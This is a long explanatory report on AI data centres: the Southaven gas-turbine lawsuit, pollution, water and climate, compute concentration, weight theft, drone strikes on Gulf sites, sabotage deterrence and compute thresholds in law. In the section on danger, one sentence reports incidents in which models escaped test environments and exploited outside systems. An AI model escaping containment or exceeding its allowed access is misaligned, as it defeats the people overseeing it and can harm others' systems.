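In July, only 13% of the turbine capacity had catalysts. SpaceXAI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026) says the company is investing to ensure that all its mobile turbines have advanced emission controls, including catalysts, but this may describe a plan. The order requires emissions tests only for the 14 turbines with catalysts, not for the 55 without them, which probably pollute most.

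Two thirds of the capacity arrived after the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, warned the company in February 2026 that it was breaking the law. The NAACP was slow to notice new turbines even while it was suing over them. Its April lawsuit concerned 27 turbines, although the state's list shows at least 34 on site by the end of March. When it asked the court in May to stop the plant, it counted 33, but there were at least 43.

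### How much pollution?

Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP alongside the Southern Environmental Law Center, has raised its estimates of the plant's emissions as the plant has grown. Its *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* says the original 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* puts the figure for 33 turbines at 2,508 tons, probably the most from any industrial site in the Memphis area. By October, the estimate had risen to more than 5,000 tons, along with more than 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

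These figures are for what the turbines could emit, not measured emissions. Actual emissions will be lower if some turbines stand idle or run below full power.

The figures still show how much a permit can matter. The six turbines added between the first two estimates account for about 800 tons, or roughly 4.5 tons per megawatt if each has a capacity of 30 MW. The county's permit for Colossus 1 allows 87 tons from about 247 MW, or 0.35 tons per megawatt, which is less than a tenth as much.

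The company says monitoring shows local air quality meets or exceeds federal standards. Earthjustice says the Memphis area already fails the national standard for smog, and that the American Lung Association gives the counties on both sides of the border an F for ozone. Both could be partly right, because the company does not name the pollutants it means, and an area can meet the standards for some pollutants while failing the one for ozone. Ozone forms downwind from emissions across a whole region, so the F grades do not show how much of the ozone comes from the turbines.

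These pollutants worsen asthma and heart disease, and there are homes within half a mile of the plant and an elementary school a mile away, so there is good reason to expect some harm. Nobody has yet shown how many people the plant has made ill. The evidence from residents consists of personal accounts. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* describes Krystal Polk, who has asthma and emptied her family's home across the street from the turbines because she feared for her health.

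The noise is easier to establish. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, told Gaffney that her children say the noise keeps them awake. Gaffney also heard it and compared it to a plane constantly taking off. A $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. Residents sued over the noise in June 2026, and one reported headaches and persistent ringing in the ears, according to Memphis Flyer (2026). The company says it is spending millions on walls and silencers and regularly changes how it runs the turbines to make them quieter.

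### The case in federal court

The NAACP argues that Mississippi had no power to exempt the turbines, because the permit requirement is federal. The company says in its defence that it relied on what the state told it. The agreed order supports the company, because the state agrees in it that running the turbines without permits broke no state rules. The order also allows 13 of the turbines with catalysts to stay longer than twelve months, because deliveries for the permanent plant are late.

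In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice moved to intervene in the lawsuit against xAI and have it dismissed. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the suit threatened national security by seeking to cut off power to AI that supports military operations. It also argued that enforcing federal law is the president's job, so the government can end a private suit it disagrees with. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models then able to support national-security work. In July the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed the motion, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). But in January, by Earthjustice's account, the agency had confirmed that large gas turbines need permits.

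Judge Debra Brown ruled against the government on 19 October. She allowed it to take part in the case but found nothing in the Clean Air Act that lets it dismiss a citizens' lawsuit. On 30 October she refused the company's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state had told the company its position, but held that the court did not have to follow that position and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

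The case can now proceed, but neither ruling shut down the plant. SuperTalk Mississippi reported that the company had turned off 11 turbines by the end of August, as the state's schedule required. The schedule allows the other 58, with a combined capacity of nearly 1,500 MW, to run until mid-December or later.

The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If Cleanview's estimate is right, Colossus 2 could earn $26 million to $31 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be about half a percent of its revenue. Even if the court treated each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be 11 to 13% of revenue. An order to stop the turbines would probably matter far more to the company than a fine.

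### After the temporary turbines

In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW power plant with 41 turbines at Southaven. Its permit sets strict emission limits, so it should pollute much less per megawatt than most of the temporary turbines, but residents will live near it for decades. The NAACP (2026) accused the regulator of violating its own policies and ignoring residents' concerns.

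The permanent plant may also be too small. Colossus 2 is expected to have 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027, which would need about 1.8 GW in total at a PUE of 1.2. The last temporary turbines have to stop in July 2027, so the grid or a new source would have to supply the 600 MW that the permanent plant couldn't. Musk has since announced two more data centres in Southaven. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that the whole development should include six data centres and create 100 jobs.

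### Cooling with water or with electricity

Data centres can get rid of heat by evaporating water or by blowing air over hot coils. In a cooling tower, fans draw air through warm water, and the water that evaporates cools the rest. Evaporating a litre removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so removing each kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 litres. A data centre that removed 100 MW of heat this way all year would evaporate about 1.3 billion litres. Real towers need somewhat more water, because operators have to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

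Google's campus in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million US gallons (1.34 billion litres) of water in 2021, according to city records. That was more than a quarter of all the water used in the city, which has about 16,000 people. An average American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so the campus used about as much as 3,200 homes. It runs Google's other services as well as AI.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, about 0.1% of what public water systems supply nationally. They can still strain supplies in a dry town, particularly since cooling towers use the most water on hot days, when other demand also peaks.

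Air cooling avoids nearly all of this water use. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled condensers and chillers. If it evaporated water instead, it would need about 9 million gallons a day at full load, as much as 30,000 homes use. But air-cooled equipment usually needs more electricity for fans and compressors, especially in hot weather, and generating that electricity for Colossus 2 adds to air pollution. If the difference were 10% of IT power (an assumed figure), the site would need about 95 MW more, or three more of the larger turbines at Southaven.

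Construction can also harm water. In August 2026 Mississippi accused SpaceXAI of starting work on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits meant to keep rain from washing dirt and chemicals into streams. At one property, beside Horn Lake Creek, inspectors found that the builders had done nothing to protect the storm drains, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). The company told investors the penalties could reach $6.1 million, equal to 244 days of violations at the maximum of $25,000 a day. It says it is cooperating with the state.

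### The climate effect in proportion

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, or 0.5% of world emissions from energy. If AI uses the same share of data-centre electricity worldwide as EPRI estimates for the United States, 15 to 25%, it causes about 0.1% of world emissions from energy. Making the chips and buildings causes further emissions.

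Data centres account for a larger share of emissions in the United States. Electricity causes about 30% of the country's energy emissions and data centres use about 4.5% of its electricity, so they account for roughly 1.4% of those emissions, and AI for 0.2 to 0.4%. If data centres used 9 to 17% of electricity in 2030, as EPRI projects, and the sources of power and the country's other emissions stayed the same, they would account for 2.7 to 5.1%. Worldwide, the agency's main forecast was that data centres would emit about 300 million tonnes in 2035. They would emit 500 million in its fastest-growth scenario, or about 1.3% of today's emissions.

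The source of electricity matters more than any of these forecasts. If Colossus 2 ran at 70% of capacity on average, with a PUE of 1.2, it would use about 7 TWh a year.

| Source of all the power | Grams of CO2 per kWh | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 550 | 3.9 |
| Efficient gas plant that reuses its exhaust heat | 370 | 2.6 |
| Average US grid | 350 | 2.5 |
| Solar | 48 | 0.3 |
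| Nuclear | 12 | 0.1 |

The solar and nuclear figures are estimates by the UN's climate panel that include building the plants and count greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The gas figures are typical values for burning the fuel and leave out methane leaks, so the comparison understates how much more gas plants emit. One data centre powered by small gas turbines would emit at least as much as 800,000 American cars, but only 0.08% of US energy emissions.

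Solar power would need batteries or another source at night, and new reactors usually take around a decade to build. A company can buy power from an existing reactor much sooner, but this does little for the climate if the reactor's former customers switch to gas power. New gas plants are quicker to build than reactors and last for decades. The three that Entergy is building for Hyperion would emit about 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at 80% of capacity and could still be running in the late 2050s.

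## Who controls the computing power, and what risks does its concentration bring?

One company may own a data centre's buildings, another may own the chips, and a third may run its models on them. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and they rent some of it to competitors. Chinese companies own about 5%. A few firms and the US government therefore have a lot of influence over who can develop AI. Concentration also puts valuable hardware and software in a few known places, which thieves or hostile states can target.

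### Owners and users

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI |
| Lake Mariner, New York | AI XPV Platform | Probably Anthropic |

Lake Mariner, a smaller site at a former coal plant on Lake Ontario, has the most complicated arrangement. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, Fluidstack leases the buildings and another company owns the chips, which Google designed.

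The owner of the chips decides who may use them and for how long, while the user decides which models to train and keeps the model weights. If Amazon stopped renting New Carlisle to Anthropic, Anthropic would lose a lot of computing capacity but could still run its models elsewhere if it found enough chips.

Agreements to rent computing power can end at short notice. In May 2026 SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites, and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The terms have since changed. Anthropic's October filing shows payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery under two agreements, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so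 Anthropic could lose some of this capacity as early as April 2027.

Anthropic has made much longer commitments elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts its future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, much of which it must pay regardless of how much it uses. That is about 15 times its annualised revenue for the first half of 2026, when it took in $16.3 billion. Revenue was growing extremely fast, but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, its largest customer.

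### How the world's chips are divided

Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing sales of the leading AI chips among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Google owned about a quarter of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of that. Epoch AI calculates that the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

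The use of computing power is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading AI developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column compares this with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
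|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the world total, an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If installation took six months, only 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the five would have used about half. The remaining computing power probably went to smaller AI companies, to models whose weights anyone can download, and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

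The leading developers' share of computing power could rise quickly. The same analysis supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Their combined share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% after five. They could not keep this up for long, because there would soon be little capacity left to take from others. If they were to continue quadrupling, world chip production would have to quadruple every year too, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to a trillion dollars a year. A large increase in their share is plausible, but the five-year figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

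The estimate for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025, amounts to roughly a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. Researchers have made a very uncertain estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, and smuggling on that scale would not change the total much. Renting could matter more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents abroad this year and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies may therefore be using about twice as much computing power as they own, although a foreign owner or government could cut off the rented half.

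### China's Horinger site

One of the largest AI data centres in China is a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. They reached that figure in five steps:

1. Satellite images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, where villages stood before. Those in the northern zone have little cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye assumed that they do not hold powerful AI chips.
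2. The cooling equipment on four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 MW of IT power.
3. Three of the four appeared to be running. The evidence included coloured smears on the fans and, at one building, what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower.
4. They assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in the three working buildings.
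5. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW of IT power now and 216 MW once the fourth building opens, probably in December 2026. The second figure would be 286 MW if no racks were empty, but Epoch AI assumes that about 24% are, based on a reported occupancy rate for the area.

The estimate of computing capacity is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of the estimate for Colossus 2.

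| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 / Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |

Colossus 2 has more power, and its chips do more computing per megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, so a shortage is unlikely to explain the gap. American export controls stop Huawei from using the best chipmaking technology, and stop Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's best chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

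Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, only 8% of what Colossus 2 should have a year earlier. Cottier and Bye found just two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of them Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for Wuhu is now 53,000, which is below Horinger's, although the two ranges probably overlap. A single site is an imperfect measure of a country, since Chinese developers could train a model across several campuses or rent chips abroad. But the gap between the largest sites is similar to the gap in national ownership, so Horinger seems to be a reasonable example.

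### Who runs data centres outside the United States?

A government can regulate data centres on its own territory, and it may also be able to regulate those abroad if the companies that run them have their headquarters at home. American law, for instance, can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in other countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far this kind of authority extends by identifying the operators of 775 data centre projects outside the United States.

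The researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about each of 193 countries and ran ordinary searches where it gave no clear answer. They recorded 26 facts about each project and checked the entries by hand. The dataset, completed in the third quarter of 2024, covers existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a combined value of $360 billion. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects had published their computing capacity, so the researchers used investment as a substitute.

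| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic companies in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combined their 48% figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. On that basis, the American government could have some legal hold over 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

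That figure could easily be wrong, and Richardson and colleagues call it a rough first estimate. If American companies ran all the projects with no identified operator, the figure would be 93%. China publishes little about its data centres, which pushes the estimate up. The search question may also have skewed the sample, because it asked about "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that suits government-backed schemes better than commercial ones. The data are from 2024 and predate the largest current plans in the Gulf.

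Even if the 76% figure is accurate, it measures legal claims, not control. The host country also has a claim, and whether an American order took effect in Abu Dhabi, for example, would depend on the company and on what the local government allowed. The finding matters more for countries that hope to become independent by building data centres at home, because a data centre run by an American company does not make them independent. It would probably also depend on American chips, since every AI project in the study that named its GPUs used American designs.

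### Do a few owners have too much power?

Companies with many chips can decide which AI developers get to grow. Demand from OpenAI and Anthropic helped push GPU rental prices up by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Startups and universities pay the higher price but cannot reserve years of capacity in advance, as those two companies do. Google and SpaceXAI rent chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and in a shortage they could put their own models first. So far both have chosen to supply Anthropic, presumably because the rent is worth more to them than the advantage they would gain by withholding chips.

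More capable AI could make it easier for those who control it to abuse power. A president or an executive who wants to break the law today needs help from soldiers, officials or engineers, some of whom will refuse. If AI could do their work, someone with enough chips would need fewer willing people. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, argues that existing checks and balances were not designed for AI that far exceeds human abilities. It calls for safeguards like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use such a system unchecked.

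How serious this risk is depends on whether AI becomes able to replace so many people and whether one group gets too far ahead for any rival to stop it. Neither can be determined from chip counts. Owning the most chips has not been enough to secure such a lead. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more computing capacity than OpenAI used, yet Epoch AI described it in May as spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic had less capacity than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but its annualised revenue still grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

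Those examples support the reply that competition is still working. No developer used much more than a tenth of the world's capacity, and smaller companies can build on models with downloadable weights. But developers can compete with each other even if the market for chips is not competitive. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can be rivals while both rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

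Concentration can also help a government regulate AI, because there are fewer companies to supervise. Cloud companies could keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, check whether developers keep their promises, and cut off those who break the law. This works best when the company that owns the computing power is different from the one using it. Google would be reporting on Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI on itself, so a regulator would need its own inspectors there. A government could abuse these powers, for example by ordering cloud companies to cut off a developer it disliked.

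The economic case against concentration is therefore better supported today than the political one. But political harm would be much harder to reverse, which is a good reason to limit both owners and governments before AI becomes capable enough for the political case to be tested.

### Stealing a model

A thief could steal an AI model by copying it, without moving any chips. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. The thief would then have the model without having paid to train it, but would still need a lot of hardware to run it for many users.

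The file containing a model's weights is far larger than a chatbot's answers, so a site can slow a theft by limiting outgoing data. At 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days. That limit would be too tight for a busy site, but even a looser one would give security staff more time to notice. Renting computing power makes the weights harder to protect, because each site that runs the model needs a copy. A developer that uses several cloud companies has to trust the staff and security of all of them.

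Harris and Harris think the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. They also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data. These public cases make espionage against AI companies very credible, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Harris and Harris rely on anonymous accounts for the claim that weights were stolen. Their April 2025 report also says that most of the companies had already improved their security somewhat.

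A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that a company might spend too little on security because slowing down to protect itself could mean losing the race to a rival, while the penalty for poor security would probably be mild. He said he was guessing at the company's thinking, but the incentive is real. If a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons, much of the damage would fall on people outside the company.

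Tampering with equipment is another risk. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, and Harris and Harris warn that many of these could be altered for spying or sabotage. Most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan, which China claims. Moving these industries to the United States would take years. Large sites increase the risk because they tend to buy thousands of copies of the same part, so a single hidden flaw could stop much of a campus.

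### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck". A nearby strike damaged the site in Bahrain, though some later reports described it as a direct hit. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the data centre certifier Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company.

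Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. This protects them from a fire or a power failure, which normally affects one place, but an attacker can target several. Drone attacks took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline at once. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

The effects lasted for months. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). This is only Iran's claim, but the long outage is well established. In September, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline. The same week, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*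 (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

The attacks disrupted general services such as storage and databases, although headlines often called the targets AI data centres. Iran's motive was probably also wider than AI. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, describes a strategy of answering military force with economic damage, which also included attacks on refineries and tourist sites. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, arguing that the United States made the data centres targets by using them for military purposes as well as civilian ones.

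The attacks are strong evidence that large data centres are hard to defend near a hostile country. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, while an attack drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An attacker would not need to hit the chips, because a data centre cannot run for long without the substations and cooling units outside it. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, much further from any likely enemy than Abu Dhabi. Distance still protects most American sites from cheap drones, but not from long-range missiles, saboteurs or hackers.

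### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the vulnerability of AI projects could help to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the cold-war theory that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

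Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, its rivals would try to stop the project before it finished. They would have reason to fear that the state could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and that the AI could endanger everyone if it didn't. Rivals might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have little to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists to some extent, and they want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what they would respond to and by building large sites away from cities.

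Visible sites matter to this plan because a state has to find a project before it can threaten it. A gigawatt campus takes years to build and is easy to track by satellite, which gives a rival time to complain, negotiate or prepare an attack. The threat would have little force if frontier AI could be trained at a few small sites that looked like ordinary buildings.

Satellite images cannot show when to act, however, because they do not reveal what the chips are doing, and AI improves gradually, with no equivalent of a missile launch. A rival could strike too early at something harmless or wait until it was too late. Spies could supply some of the missing information, as could inspections if both sides agreed to them. Deterrence can work without an exact limit, since some governments are cautious when they are unsure what a rival will tolerate. But a government that misjudged what its rival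 would tolerate could start a war that neither side wanted.

An attack would also be more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. The four AI data centres near the top of both Epoch AI rankings hold about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 18% of all the capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and the worldwide total has grown since. Destroying all four would be an enormous act of war, but most of the world's AI chips would survive, along with any copies of the models stored elsewhere. A company that had learned to train across distant campuses could continue at a slower pace.

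The best-known precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010. It did not start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and later enriched more uranium than before. The Gulf attacks are weaker evidence for MAIM than they may seem, because Iran was already under attack and was retaliating against an economic target. Bombing a data centre in Tennessee during peacetime to stop an AI project would be a very different choice for China, because the United States could respond with nuclear weapons.

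Despite its name, the threat is also not equally mutual. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI capacity, so China has fewer data centres to lose than the United States does. If the United States destroyed Horinger, China would lose computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, whereas Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million. To deter China equally, the United States would probably have to threaten something other than AI, which would make a conflict harder to limit.

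If governments took the threat seriously, they would also have reason to put data centres underground or spread them over many smaller sites. Both would be expensive, and a rival might notice the construction. But if either worked, rivals would find it harder to monitor AI development, and MAIM depends on that monitoring. The plan seems more useful as a warning that a race could provoke sabotage than as a way to keep two countries at a safe pace for years.

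## Does a larger data centre mean a more dangerous model?

A larger data centre does not necessarily hold a more dangerous model. It lets a company train with more computation, run more copies of a model and test more research ideas, and any of these can add to the danger. But the largest sites can now exceed the training-compute thresholds in AI laws within two days, and sites that satellites would probably miss can exceed the lowest threshold in a few months. Training compute still helps regulators choose which models to examine first, but it is a poor guide to which of those models could do serious harm.

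### The case for compute governance

A government that wanted to limit the dangers of AI could regulate the data, the algorithms, the finished models or the computing power behind them. Regulating computing power is called compute governance. *Verification of Frontier AI*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, sets out the case for it. Advanced AI needs compute, which can be detected, counted and withheld, and is concentrated in few hands. Data and algorithms have few of these properties because anyone can copy them, and even a trained model fits on a portable drive. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that uses electricity, gives off heat and does a known number of operations a second.

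Frontier models need large amounts of compute. The board says the amount used to train them has doubled about every six months for a decade, which compounds to roughly a millionfold increase. Companies would hardly have paid for that if small training runs worked as well.

There is also good evidence that the supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few governments can therefore influence who gets the best chips, and the United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the restrictions have probably had a large effect.

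Satellite images reveal large sites but not the chips inside them. Owners can easily count the computing operations they run, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to check them. Withholding compute also causes resentment. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, quote a French government commission that accused the United States of using AI rules to slow its foreign competitors.

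### From more compute to more danger

Compute governance is based on the assumptions that more training compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Both generally hold, with important exceptions.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which it practises solving problems. The results of pretraining are fairly predictable. More computation lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

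Loss is a much less reliable guide to the finished model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025, and it predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3. Yet o3, which came out about two months later, scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. The difference is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models. OpenAI gave them far more reinforcement learning, and they work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the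 same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

These comparisons make it risky to rank models by the size of their training runs. They don't show that compute is unimportant, since reinforcement learning uses it too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused it.

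A model's danger depends only partly on its capability. A model has to be fairly capable before it can break into a computer network or help to design a pathogen. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Much weaker models could not have done this. But the danger also depends on what a model is good at, how it tends to behave, what safeguards surround it and who can use it. If a thief copied the weights and removed the safeguards, the model would become far more dangerous with almost no further training.

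Models built for narrow purposes can be worrying at a much smaller scale. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California's frontier AI law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

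The size of a data centre is even less direct evidence of how dangerous a model is. A large site may be used to train a new model, run old ones for millions of users or choose advertisements. Three companies use Colossus 2, and their models may not be equally dangerous.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use compute thresholds. So did Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. These measures differ in whether a duty depends on the model, the company or the site.

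| Rule | Threshold | What it attaches to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | Model | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations in training, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Model and company | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations in training and $500 million revenue | Model and company | Takes effect in January 2027 |
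| Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations in training | Model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Site | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, cluster operators | Enough compute for a customer to train a covered model | Site operator | Vetoed in 2024 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it seems equally capable.

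SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run, towards its computing threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no particular standard for these documents, so a company must explain how it handles the risks but does not have to meet a set level of safety.

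New York's law is similar, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both with an Illinois law that also requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

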